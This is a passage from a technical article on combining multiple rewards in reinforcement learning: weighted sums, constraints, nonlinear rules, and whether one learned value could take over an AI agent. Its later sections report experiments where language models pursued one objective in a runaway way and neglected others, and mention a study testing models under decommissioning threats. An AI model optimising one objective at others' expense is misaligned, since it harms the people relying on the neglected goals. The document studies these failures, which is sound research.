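- the group as a whole also maximizes expected utility;
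- if every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The weights are positive if the group also prefers every gamble that is better for some members and worse for none. We can apply the theorem to an agent by treating each objective as a member of the group.

The proof is short. Describe each gamble by the list of its expected utilities for the members. By the third condition, two gambles with the same list have the same value for the group, so the group's utility is some function f of the list. Now take two gambles with lists x and y, and choose the first with probability t and the second otherwise. This gives the list tx + (1 − t)y. Since the group maximizes expected utility too,

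f(tx + (1 − t)y) = t f(x) + (1 − t) f(y).

The only functions with this property are weighted sums, possibly with a constant added.

People who reject the conclusion often reject the second condition. A parent with one sweet and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the sweet to either child. But an expected-utility maximizer who values those two outcomes equally must value the coin toss the same as either one. The parent cares about giving each child a fair chance, which the weighted sum leaves out. Relaxing the unanimity condition slightly changes the conclusion less. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's utility only nearly respects unanimous preferences, it is correspondingly close to a weighted sum.

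Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities, but the rewards in a training run are usually raw quantities such as litres, tokens or metres per second. Suppose a town's utility from water is the square root of the number of litres per person. The first 25 litres add 5 units of utility, while going from 75 to 100 litres adds only 1.34. A weighted sum of litres and money treats the two increases as equal. The theorem instead supports adding the square root to the utility of money, which gives a rule that is nonlinear in litres.

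Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Doubling a member's utility function and halving their weight changes neither the member's choices nor the group's. A weight therefore has no meaning until someone decides how to compare one member's units with another's. Harsanyi argued that whether the weights have an objective basis depends on how much we know about the individuals. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that the economist Amartya Sen doubted the theorem had much bearing on social ethics. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses the "standard objection" that the utilities may not measure well-being. So designers can't use the theorem to justify equal weights, or giving every reward the same range or standard deviation.

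Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that when the members' or the group's preferences are incomplete, a set of aggregation rules replaces the single weighted sum. For example, suppose a designer accepts any weight on A from 0.4 to 0.6 and ranks one policy above another only if its weighted sum is higher under all these weights. P2 and P3 then both rank above P4, but neither ranks above the other.

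Harsanyi's theorem also allows crowding out but doesn't imply it. In an online comment, the philosopher Jake Nebel points out that one person's utility can outweigh everyone else's without limit only under an extra assumption, such as unbounded utilities. If the utilities of A and B both range from 0 to 1, a gain in A's utility can make up for the loss of all of B's only if A's weight is at least as large as B's.

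### What weights does a constraint imply?

Designers often set a minimum for one objective instead of a weight. Suppose a designer wants as much A as possible with an expected return of at least 5 on B. In the running example, P2 exceeds this requirement and P3 misses it. The best policy is an even mixture of the two, with expected returns of 9.5 on A and 5 on B.

To find the matching weights, let one unit of B count as much as λ units of A, and maximize

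A + λ(B − 5).

The number λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of the requirement. Between P2 and P3, each extra unit of B costs one unit of A, so λ is 1 and the two weights are equal. Other requirements have other prices:

| Required return on B | Price of one more unit of B, in units of A | Matching weight on A | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0 | 1 | P3 |
| Between 2 and 8 | 1 | 1/2 | A mixture of P2 and P3 |
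| Between 8 and 8.5 | 5 | 1/6 | A mixture of P1 and P2 |

Requirements of 3, 5 and 7 all have a matching weight of 1/2, although they need different mixtures. At that weight, P2, P3 and all their mixtures tie, so even the right weight doesn't determine which policy to use. An algorithm that happens to return P3 misses the requirement by 3 units. In his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier is enough the "scalarization fallacy".

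Algorithms can get around this by adjusting λ during training, raising it when B is too low and lowering it when B is too high. But if the agent fully retrains after each small adjustment, it switches back and forth between P2 and P3. Szepesvári recommends changing the policy slowly and λ quickly, and found that this worked in a small simulation, although he had not seen a complete proof. If the agent does switch and λ stays within limits, the average return on B has to approach 5, so the agent spends half its time on each policy. Picking one of the saved policies at random then gives the even mixture.

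This solution needs a reward that changes over time. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that a family of problems that includes constrained ones cannot be written with a fixed reward function. The solution also needs some randomness. With one constraint, the best policy has to randomize in at most one state, which is the first state in this example.

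If the designer accepts only deterministic policies, there may be no matching weights. For example, among the deterministic policies that return at least 10 on A, P4 has the highest return on B, but no positive weights select it.

Bowling and colleagues show that constraints can violate the independence and continuity axioms. The running example violates independence. If at least 5 is required on B, the even mixture is better than P3, which misses the requirement. But if a coin toss decides whether the agent follows P2 or the chosen policy, the preference reverses. Choosing the even mixture then gives (8, 6.5) on average, while choosing P3 gives (9.5, 5), which has more A and still meets the requirement.

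This reversal makes sense if the limit is real, as with a legal cap on average emissions. But a strict limit rules out a policy that returns 4.99 on B, however high its return on A. If a small shortfall does little harm, a penalty for the shortfall is closer to what the designer wants.

### A test for designers

Before trusting a weighted sum, a designer can make five checks:

1. Write the weights as a trade in ordinary units, such as kilometres driven per crash, and consider the largest trade the agent could make. If the trade is acceptable for small amounts but not for large ones, the exchange rate isn't constant.
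2. Compare 5 units of an objective for certain with an even chance of 0 or 10. If they aren't equally good, averages of the raw quantity don't measure what matters.
3. Ask whether any objective is really a minimum requirement. If so, set the requirement directly and let the algorithm adjust the price.
4. Apply the sum to outputs the agent has already produced, and look at the pairs it ranks differently from the most important objective.
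5. Train the agent at several weights and compare the policies on either side of each jump.

*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gives an example of the fourth check. The researchers trained search agents with one reward for answer accuracy and another for progress in finding the right documents, both between 0 and 1. With a weight of 0.25 on document retrieval, a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. But an answer with an accuracy of 0.6 and full retrieval progress scores 0.85, while one with an accuracy of 0.8 and no progress scores only 0.8. To see how often such reversals happen, the researchers tried several weights on 3,840 saved runs before training with the combined reward. They counted how many of 2,617 pairs of answers with different accuracy changed order, and how often an advantage changed sign.

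The fifth check can show whether better weights would help. At a jump, the two policies have nearly the same weighted sum, so a designer whose weights are right should find them about equally good. If the designer clearly prefers one of them, different weights may be enough. But if the designer would prefer a compromise to either policy, they need a rule other than a weighted sum.

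## What do nonlinear rules change, and what do they cost?

Under a nonlinear rule, the exchange rate between objectives depends on how much of each the agent already has. Such a rule can select policies in concave parts of the Pareto front and stop one objective from taking over. But most nonlinear rules still depend on the units used to measure each reward, and they make training harder because standard algorithms need rewards that add up over time.

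### Three rules on the running example

The minimum rule scores a policy by its lowest return, and the product rule multiplies the returns. The Chebyshev rule from the Deep Sea Treasure studies picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from a reference point is smallest. Here the reference point is (12.5, 8.5), the highest return any of the four policies gets on A and the highest any gets on B. The weights are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B.

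| Policy | Returns on A and B | Minimum | Product | Largest weighted shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | (4, 8.5) | 4 | 34 | 5.67 |
| P2 | (6.5, 8) | 6.5 | 52 | 4 |
| P3 | (12.5, 2) | 2 | 25 | 2.17 |
| P4 | (10, 2.5) | 2.5 | 25 | 2 |

The minimum and the product both pick P2. No weighted sum with positive weights can pick P4, but the Chebyshev rule does when the weight on A is between 0.5 and about 0.72. With other weights, it can pick any of the other three policies. Roijers and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Perny and Weng that the Chebyshev rule can select any policy on the Pareto front.

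If randomized policies are available and only averages matter, nonlinear rules can also determine the mixture, which a weighted sum leaves open. The minimum and the product then both choose P2 with probability 7/8 and P3 with probability 1/8, which returns 7.25 on each objective. Under the Chebyshev rule, the best mixture of P2 and P3 makes the two weighted shortfalls equal. With weight v on A, it returns

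6 + 6.5v on A and 8.5 − 6.5v on B

for any v of at least 1/13. The engineer who wanted a return of 5 on B can therefore get it by setting v to 0.54, and small changes in v no longer cause jumps.

The minimum depends only on the worst objective, so (6.5, 8) and (6.5, 800) get the same score. Roijers and colleagues use a version of the Chebyshev rule that breaks such ties by also subtracting a tiny multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls. The minimum is still a natural choice for someone who wants to treat objectives fairly. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops an algorithm for maximizing it and reports better results than existing methods.

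### What happens when the units change

Suppose we record A in units a hundred times smaller, so that P1 returns (400, 8.5), P2 returns (650, 8), and so on. Every product becomes a hundred times larger, so the product rule still picks P2. But B's return is now always the lower one, so the minimum picks P1. An objective can therefore take over the minimum when its returns are small, rather than large as in a weighted sum.

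The Chebyshev rule also depends on units. If the reference point is moved to (1250, 8.5) and the weights stay the same, the rule selects P3, because any shortfall on A outweighs the shortfall on B. Dividing the weight on A by a hundred makes it select P4 again.

The product has a different weakness because its ranking of policies depends on where zero is set. If every policy gets an extra 100 units of A, the products become 884, 852, 225 and 275, so P1 replaces P2 as the best policy. The same bonus would not change the ranking under a weighted sum. Negative returns are a worse problem, since (−3, −3) has a product of 9, which is higher than the 4 for (2, 2). In Deep Sea Treasure, where the return on time is always negative, the product would fall if the submarine collected more treasure in the same time.

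### Diminishing returns

Taking logarithms turns the product into ln A + ln B without changing the ranking. The logarithm is concave, so each extra unit of A or B adds less than the one before. At P2, a small gain in A makes up for a loss of B about 1.2 times its size. At P3, where A is high and B is low, a small gain in A makes up for a loss of B only 0.16 times its size.

Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a family of such rules that is common in the design of communication networks. Each return x contributes

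x^(1−α)/(1 − α),

and the rule adds up the contributions. With α = 0, this is the plain sum. As α approaches 1, the ranking approaches that of the product, and as α grows very large, it approaches that of the minimum. In the running example, every α above 0 picks P2. P2 and P3 both return 14.5 in total, but P2 divides it more evenly between the objectives.

A concave rule doesn't necessarily stop an objective with unlimited rewards from taking over. Suppose B counts at its full value, A counts through a utility function, and an agent with P2's returns of (6.5, 8) can give up all of its B to get more A. The trade is worthwhile if the return on A rises above these levels:

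| Utility of A | Return on A needed to make up for losing all of B |
|---|---|
| A | 14.5 |
| √A | 111 |
| ln A | about 19,400 |
| 10(1 − e^(−A/10)) | no amount is enough |

The square root and the logarithm only increase the gain in A needed to outweigh a loss of B, because both grow without limit. The last function never exceeds 10, so from P2 it can rise by at most 5.2, which is less than the 8 units of B that the agent could lose. A ceiling protects B only if it is low enough. The product also protects B, because a return of zero on B makes the product zero, but the agent would still let B fall to 0.01 if A rose above 5,200.

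Gambles are another reason to bound the utility function. The earlier gamble with prizes of 2, 4, 8 and so on has an infinite expected value, but an agent that takes the logarithm of each prize before averaging values it the same as a guaranteed prize of 4. If the prizes were e², e⁴, e⁸ and so on, the expected logarithm would also be infinite. Only a bounded utility function keeps the expected utility of every gamble finite. If the agent averages the prizes before taking the logarithm, even the original gamble still has infinite value.

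### Thresholds and strict priority

Like the constraints in the previous section, a threshold rule sets a minimum for one objective and then maximizes another. Among the four deterministic policies, it picks P2 if B must be at least 5 and P4 if A must be at least 10.

Strict priority ranks policies by the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. It picks P3 if A comes first and P1 if B comes first, even though P1 earns 2.5 fewer units of A than P2 and only half a unit more of B. One objective takes over by design, and if returns can take any value, ties are so rare that the other objectives hardly ever matter. Designers can soften this by adding a threshold, so that the next objective counts once the first reaches it.

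Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) note in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that it may be impossible to express strict priority as a single score. Suppose the returns on A and B can each take any value in some range. Each possible return on A would need its own interval of scores, to leave room for different returns on B. These intervals couldn't overlap, so each would contain a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there aren't enough intervals for every possible return on A. An agent can still follow strict priority by comparing the returns directly. If there are finitely many policies, a large enough weight on A gives the same ranking, by the takeover condition.

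### A softer version of the minimum

Soft maximin rules give the most weight to the objective that is doing worst while still counting the others. One such rule converts each gain x into ln(1 + x) and each negative value x into 1 − e^(−x), then adds the results. Each additional unit of loss lowers the total by more than the one before, while each additional unit of gain raises it by less. A gain of 4.6 on one objective offsets a loss of 1 on another, but offsetting a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 194 million.

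These numbers depend on the units. With units ten times larger for both objectives, the loss of 3 becomes 0.3, and a gain of 0.42 makes up for it. That gain is 4.2 in the old units, compared with the 194 million needed before.

In a simple simulation, an agent needs both food and drink. Each step on the food tile adds 0.1 to food and takes 0.09 from drink, while each step on the drink tile adds 0.02 to drink and takes 0.018 from food. A step on the tile between them takes 0.001 from both. The plain sum rises by 0.01 on the food tile and 0.002 on the drink tile, so the policy that maximizes it is to stay on the food tile while drink falls without limit. Agents trained on the plain sum settled on one resource. Soft maximin agents spent about 57% of their time on the drink tile and 11% on the food tile, which kept both resources from running down.

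The experimenters then added a tile with gold. When it gave a reward of 1.6 per step, the soft maximin agents let food and drink run slightly short to collect it, spending about 258 of 5,000 steps on the tile. Under a bounded rule that uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains too, agents spent only 40 steps there. The logarithm made the agents more responsive to a valuable opportunity but also allowed large rewards to outweigh small deficits.

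In a test on side effects, the results depended heavily on the scale of the penalty. An agent had to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, and received a penalty for moving the box at all. After training, the average score was 40 with a threshold on the penalty, 4.4 with soft maximin and −4 with the plain sum. When the experimenters multiplied the penalty by 10, soft maximin also scored 40. The plain sum reached 40 when they multiplied the penalty by 100, so a larger weight would have solved this problem without a nonlinear rule.

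In another task, agents carried bottles and risked dropping one at every step when they held two. This risk sometimes stopped agents with a strict threshold from making progress during training.

### Nonlinear scores don't add up

Unlike a weighted sum, a nonlinear rule generally gives a different result when it scores each reward separately and adds the scores than when it scores the total reward. Roijers and colleagues give an example in which the agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. They use the Chebyshev rule with equal weights of 0.5 and reference point (3, 3), and negate the shortfall so that higher scores are better. The total, (3, 3), equals the reference point and scores 0. But each reward on its own falls short by 3 on one objective, so it scores −1.5 before the tie-breaking term and −1.515 with it, and the two scores add up to −3.03.

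An engineer therefore can't apply the rule to each reward and hand the result to a standard algorithm. The three actions in White's example give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), whose minimums are 0, 0 and 1. An agent trained on these minimums would always choose the third action, although alternating between the first two earns more on both objectives when the discount factor is 0.9.

Other per-step rewards don't solve the problem in general. An even mixture of P1 and P3 returns (8.25, 5.25), so its minimum is 5.25, compared with 4 for P1 and 2 for P3. Under any single reward, the mixture's value is the average of the values of P1 and P3, so no single reward can rank the mixture above both, as the minimum does.

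Skalse and Abate, whose theorem says that only weighted sums can fit a single reward, work out which rules it excludes:

- Strict priority, if at least two objectives vary between policies and rank them neither identically nor in exactly opposite order.
- The minimum, unless one objective has the lowest return under every policy.
- Counting how many thresholds a policy meets, if some policies meet a threshold that others miss.
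- Meeting a threshold on one objective and then maximizing another, unless all policies meet it, none exceeds it, or both objectives rank policies identically.

They prove a similar result about risk. Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 0 or 11, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A concave function of the return can represent this preference. But if the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all possible histories the same way, their returns differ only by a positive factor and an added constant. A designer therefore can't produce the square root or logarithm of the return by changing the reward for each state and action.

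Training on a complex task rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce. Both results assume that the states stay the same, so an agent that keeps track of past rewards can get around them.

### The best action can depend on past rewards

Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to maximize the smaller of its two totals. In its current state, it can earn either (4, 4) or (0, 5):

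| Rewards so far | Total after (4, 4) | Total after (0, 5) | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (7, 7) | (3, 8) | (4, 4) |
| (5, 0) | (9, 4) | (5, 5) | (0, 5) |

Both rows have the same state and available actions but different best actions, so a policy that depends only on the state must sometimes choose the wrong action.

The usual remedy is to add the rewards received so far to the state. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses this method to make policies fairer. Vamplew and colleagues point out that the state may also need to include the time step. An agent can reach the same place with the same total at different times, and discounting makes future rewards count for less the later it arrives.

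The extra information can make a small problem very large. White's example has one state and three actions, but after ten steps the agent's total could take up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different values.

Some tasks don't require a record of earlier rewards. The agent can choose its actions from the state alone if it always reaches a given state with the same reward total, or if it receives all its rewards at the end. Language model training often meets the second condition because the rewards apply to complete answers. A conditional reward for short, correct answers can then multiply two rewards without tracking earlier ones.

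### Agents may need rewards after training

Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose actions depend on past rewards must keep receiving rewards after training, even if it has stopped learning. An ordinary agent with a fixed policy no longer needs them at that point.

In their example, the agent first receives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. It then chooses between the same two rewards, and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. If it can see the first reward, it picks the other one and always ends with (4, 4), a utility of 4. If it can't, it picks the same reward again half the time and gets a utility of 0, so its average utility is 2.

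Rewards remain available in a video game or in online trading, but they may not for robots. Engineers sometimes measure a robot's rewards with motion capture, thermal cameras or other equipment that exists only in the laboratory, or with information only a simulator can provide. Even if the equipment is available later, it may fail.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards. This works poorly if the agent learned its policy with the real rewards and switches to predictions afterwards. In the example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2, 2), so the agent can't tell which reward it received. Suppose the agent can also choose a safe route at the start that always ends with (3, 3). The original route is worth 4 with real rewards but only 2 with predicted ones, while the safe route is worth 3 either way, so the better choice depends on which rewards the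 agent uses. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training too if the real ones won't be available later.

### Learning is slower and less reliable

An agent can also learn the wrong policy when it averages returns before applying a nonlinear rule. Vamplew and colleagues use three objectives and define utility as twice the first return minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, for a utility of 9 either way. A second action always gives (8, −3, −3), for a utility of 7. But Q-learning stores the average result of the first action, (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore chooses the second action, which is worse when judged by the utility of each run.

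This was tested with 100 trials at each of many training settings. All but one of the trials at learning rates of 0.7 or below ended with the wrong action. The same error can occur in a deterministic environment. If an action leads to a state where two further actions have equal utility, an agent that breaks ties at random again learns the average of their returns. Always breaking ties in the same way reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

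Algorithms that adjust the policy directly, instead of estimating the value of each action, have a different problem. Under a concave rule, the weight of an objective depends on the slope of its utility function at the policy's expected return, which the agent has to estimate from a few runs. Suppose the utility is a logarithm, whose slope at x is 1/x, and the true expected return is 2, so the correct slope is 1/2. If the agent estimates the return from one run, and runs return 1 or 3 with equal probability, the estimated slope is 1 or 1/3, which averages 2/3. The agent therefore gives the objective a third too much weight on average, and repeating the procedure doesn't correct the error.

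Ganesh and Aggarwal show how much this bias can increase the number of samples needed. To get within ε of the best possible score, earlier methods of this kind needed a number of samples proportional to ε⁻⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, while ordinary reinforcement learning needs ε⁻². Reducing the error to a tenth therefore took 10,000 times as many samples with those methods, compared with 100 times as many in ordinary reinforcement learning.

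A different way of estimating the slope reduces the requirement to ε⁻². The agent draws a batch size at random, taking 2 runs with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on up to a limit. It calculates how much the slope estimate changes between the first half of the batch and the whole batch, multiplies that change by the batch size, and adds the result to an estimate from a single run. On average, this gives the same answer as always using the largest batch. Each possible batch size adds only one run to the average, since 8 runs with probability 1/8, for example, average to one run. With a limit of 1,024 runs, each estimate therefore takes about 10 runs on average.

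For smoother rules, Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that plain averages are enough to reach ε⁻², because the bias shrinks faster as the batch grows. This result covers the family of rules with α above 0 if every return stays above some positive number. But all their guarantees assume that the rule's slopes change gradually, which excludes the minimum, the Chebyshev rule and sharp thresholds. For the Chebyshev rule, Roijers and colleagues point to a method by Perny and Weng that finds the best policy with linear programming, but it requires a complete model of the task.

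## What do these results imply for an AI agent with several learned values?

In the cases so far, a designer combines the rewards in a weighted sum. Training may also leave an agent with several values of its own, such as a tendency to tell the truth and to finish its tasks. Here, a value is something the agent has learned to favour, not an entry in a value vector. One worry is that one of these values will crowd out the rest as the agent gets better at planning.

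### The takeover argument

We can write this worry as an argument with four premises:

1. The agent scores each plan by adding up the plan's scores on its different values.
2. The weights in this sum are fixed.
3. An agent that plans better considers more plans, including more extreme ones.
4. As the number of plans grows, the spread of scores on one value grows faster than the spread on the others.

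Therefore, if the agent plans well enough, that one value decides what it does.

Suppose an agent has two values, A and B, with weights w_A and w_B. By the same reasoning as in the takeover condition, the plan it chooses can fall short of the highest score on A by at most (w_B/w_A) × S_B, where S_B is the spread of scores on B. If A's spread grows faster than B's, this maximum shortfall shrinks as a fraction of A's spread.

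For a concrete case, suppose the agent draws n plans at random. A plan scores above a on A with probability 1/a, for any a of at least 1, and above b on B with probability e^(−b), and the two scores are independent. On average, n × (1/a) × e^(−b) plans beat both levels. This number equals 1 when

b = ln(n/a),

which is roughly the Pareto front of the plans the agent can expect to find. The highest score on A is about n, so it grows in proportion to the number of plans. The highest score on B is about ln n, so it grows only logarithmically.

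This front is one large dent, so a weighted sum selects one of its two ends. With weight 0.1 on A and 0.9 on B, the ends compare as follows:

| Plans considered | Highest score on A | Highest score on B | Weighted sum at A's end | Weighted sum at B's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 10 | 4.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.2 | 1,000 | 8.4 |

The agent switches to A's end at 33 plans. Cutting the weight on A to 0.01 delays the switch to 641 plans, and cutting it to 0.001 delays it to about 9,100.

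Because the scores are independent, the plan with the highest score on A scores 1 on B on average, the same as a plan picked at random. Better planning therefore stops raising the average score on B but doesn't lower it. That average would be lower if the best plans for A tended to be bad for B.

### Does a trained agent add up its values?

The theorems in the earlier sections describe which policies maximize a designer's weighted sum of rewards. They aren't evidence about whether a trained network combines its values this way. During training, the reward sum determines how the algorithm changes the network. After training, the network usually acts without receiving any reward, and it doesn't have to contain a separate number for each value, let alone add those numbers up. It may have learned a collection of habits that happened to earn a high reward.

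Harsanyi's theorem offers better support, because it can apply to an agent's own values as well as to a designer's objectives. But a trained agent may not meet the theorem's conditions, such as maximizing expected utility. The theorem also allows utilities that level off, and the premise about growing spread can fail for such utilities.

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner propose a different account of how values work, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarizes in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). In this theory, a value is an influence on decisions, called a shard, that certain situations activate. Shards form through reinforcement. If someone tells a joke and feels rewarded when a friend smiles, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke, making similar thoughts more likely in similar situations. Pope and Turner developed the theory for human values, so applying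 it to an AI agent assumes that training forms the agent's values in a similar way.

Pope and Turner describe decisions as a kind of bidding. A shard for juice bids for plans that the person expects to lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that don't. They give no equation for combining the bids, so whether bidding amounts to a fixed weighted sum depends on the equation one chooses.

Suppose the agent adds up the shards' bids, and the situation alone determines how active each shard is. Bidding within a single situation is then a weighted sum, and A can take over as it does in the table. But the weights differ between situations, so the agent could end up with a policy like P4 in the running example, which no fixed positive weights can select.

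A shard's activity could also depend on the plan the agent is considering. Someone who imagines hurting a friend may feel a much stronger objection than usual. In the worked case, suppose B's shard blocks every plan that scores below 3 on B. About 5% of plans pass, and the best of them scores about 0.05n on A. Better planning still raises the score on A, but the agent never chooses a plan that scores below 3 on B, however well it scores on A.

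One value can still take over an agent that doesn't add its rewards together. In the brain of the lamprey, a jawless fish, regions for behaviours such as fleeing and mating compete for control of the muscles, and the region with the strongest signal wins. If an agent chose between A's favourite plan and B's favourite plan in this way, with the same weights of 0.1 and 0.9, A would win once there were 31 or more plans.

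### When do extra plans change the balance?

When an agent considers more plans, the highest score available on any value never falls, but it may not rise much. For example, an agent that manages a warehouse can't ship more goods than the warehouse holds, however many plans it considers.

Even when scores keep rising, the balance between values depends on how common extreme scores are. Suppose the scores on A and B both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The front is then roughly part of a circle,

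a² + b² = 2 ln n,

and it bulges outwards. With equal weights and 10,000 plans, the agent picks a plan that scores about 3.0 on each value, or 71% of the highest score on either. More plans make the circle larger without changing its shape, so the weights keep their meaning however well the agent plans.

A value can also saturate, meaning that its score stops rising beyond some point. Suppose scores on A in the original case can't exceed 10. Of 10,000 plans, about 1,000 reach this ceiling, and an agent with equal weights picks the one with the highest B score. That score is about 6.9, compared with 9.2 for the best of all 10,000 plans. Without the ceiling, the agent would pick the plan that scores 10,000 on A, and its B score would be random. With the ceiling, the agent picks a plan that scores 10 on A if A's weight is above about 0.20, however many plans it considers.

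An agent's ordinary behaviour gives little evidence of whether its learned values saturate, because the agent rarely encounters plans extreme enough to reveal the difference. Two agents could behave identically throughout training even if the same value levels off in one and keeps growing in the other.

### Could the agent prevent the takeover itself?

An agent that foresees the takeover could limit its own search or cap A, but it has no reason to if it judges everything by the fixed sum. With weight 0.1 on A, searching 10,000 plans instead of 10 raises its best weighted sum from 2.2 to 1,000. The agent would therefore count the wider search as a large improvement, even though B no longer affects the choice.

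An agent would have a reason to guard against the takeover if it treated extreme scores on A as probable errors, or if B's shard were active while it decided how to plan. In both cases, the agent would be using something other than the fixed sum. Self-control also doesn't always protect the smaller values. For example, someone who could edit their own desires might keep one great ambition and delete their taste for good food.

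### Should designers build in several objectives?

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018), Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues observe that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require decisions that consider several, possibly conflicting, factors. Designers can express these frameworks as utility functions, but they argue that the usual method of maximizing a single expected utility is poorly suited to such decisions. They recommend keeping the utilities separate and choosing actions with a nonlinear rule.

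*Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, a reply to Silver and colleagues, applies this argument to their claim that maximizing one simple reward could produce general intelligence. Their example is an agent that develops wide-ranging abilities in order to collect pebbles. The reply compares this agent to the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that sacrifices everything else to make more paperclips.

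In principle, a single utility function can keep one objective from taking over, because the danger comes from a reward that grows without limit. The function can give each objective diminishing returns or a ceiling and still satisfy the axioms of expected utility. But an agent with such a function may have to keep track of its past rewards on each objective, so in practice it often needs to keep those rewards separate, as Vamplew and colleagues recommend.

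A more serious limitation is that extra objectives protect only what the designer thought to include. An agent that maximizes the smaller of its returns on A and B has no reason to preserve C.

### Do language models keep their objectives in balance?

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They built four simple text simulations and ran each model 10 times in each simulation, for 100 steps per run. At every step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards. The simulations never added the rewards together.

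In one simulation, the model chose how much to eat to keep a single bodily level near a target, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Another had two such levels, which were independent. In a third, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two running totals, with logarithmic rewards and a penalty for letting the totals drift apart. In the last, it harvested a crop that grew back more slowly when little of it remained.

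Both models mostly succeeded with a single level. Harvesting went less well, since Claude tended to take too much and GPT-4o mini too little. The most striking failures came with two objectives:

| Task | Model | What happened | Result after step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | GPT-4o mini | Kept raising B from step 42 | A 5 above target, B 227 above |
| Two levels | GPT-4o mini | Raised B in ever larger amounts from step 31 | A 3 above target, B 10,978 above |
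| Two totals | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gave everything to A from step 11 | A 1,076, B 154 |
| Two totals, with a hint to balance them | GPT-4o mini | Gave everything to B from step 6 | A 125, B 1,105 |

Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked these runs as illustrations and don't report failure rates, so the table can't show how common such failures are. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, an online post about the same experiment, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they started to fail. The hint improved performance considerably.

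Maximizing the sum of the displayed rewards would not produce these failures, although they look like a takeover. In the task with two totals, Claude earned 254 points for harvesting by favouring A, but could have earned 337 by ending with 615 units on each. The penalty for imbalance makes the difference much larger. At the last step alone, Claude earned 0.9 points for A and lost 460 for the imbalance. In the task with two levels, eating one more unit earned 1 point, but once the level was far above its target, it also added 10 points of penalty at every remaining step.

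Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training may have favoured linear sums, and they note that a 2022 method for training a helpful and harmless assistant weighted those two objectives linearly. If a model added up the raw units and ignored the rewards, every way of dividing the units would give the same combined total of 1,230, so the sum would not favour balancing the totals or making either one larger.

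The takeover argument also doesn't explain when the takeover happened or which objective Claude favoured. The options did not become more extreme during a run of the two-totals task, yet Claude divided its units fairly evenly for several steps before giving them all to A. It favoured A in some trials and B in others. The two objectives had almost the same reward rules, so a difference in spread is unlikely to have determined which one it favoured.

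Another possible explanation is that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions. A later version of *BioBlue* proposes this as its main hypothesis, but leaves open why the runaway behaviour appeared only with several objectives. To test the takeover argument more directly, researchers could give a model the same two objectives with increasingly long lists of plans, and see whether its choices shift towards one objective.

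Agents can also fail at long tasks without any conflict between values. In Vending-Bench, which Pihlakas and colleagues cite as related work, models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went badly wrong, for example because it forgot orders or misread delivery schedules. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" when agents move away from their original objectives during long tasks. Forgetting can cause this drift even in an agent with only one objective.

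*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) tested five models in a long grid game with hidden information, noisy observations and changing conditions. The models' rankings changed with the conditions, and success under ideal conditions did not reliably carry over to harder ones. The study recommends training and testing agents on completion, efficiency and safety costs together, rather than on a single measure of success.

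Outside instructions can also upset the balance between objectives. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) examines whether models that make ecologically sound choices still do so when they must meet a quota, are threatened with decommissioning or are told to treat one metric as their only objective. A model that obeys that last instruction gives the other objectives no weight, whatever their spread.
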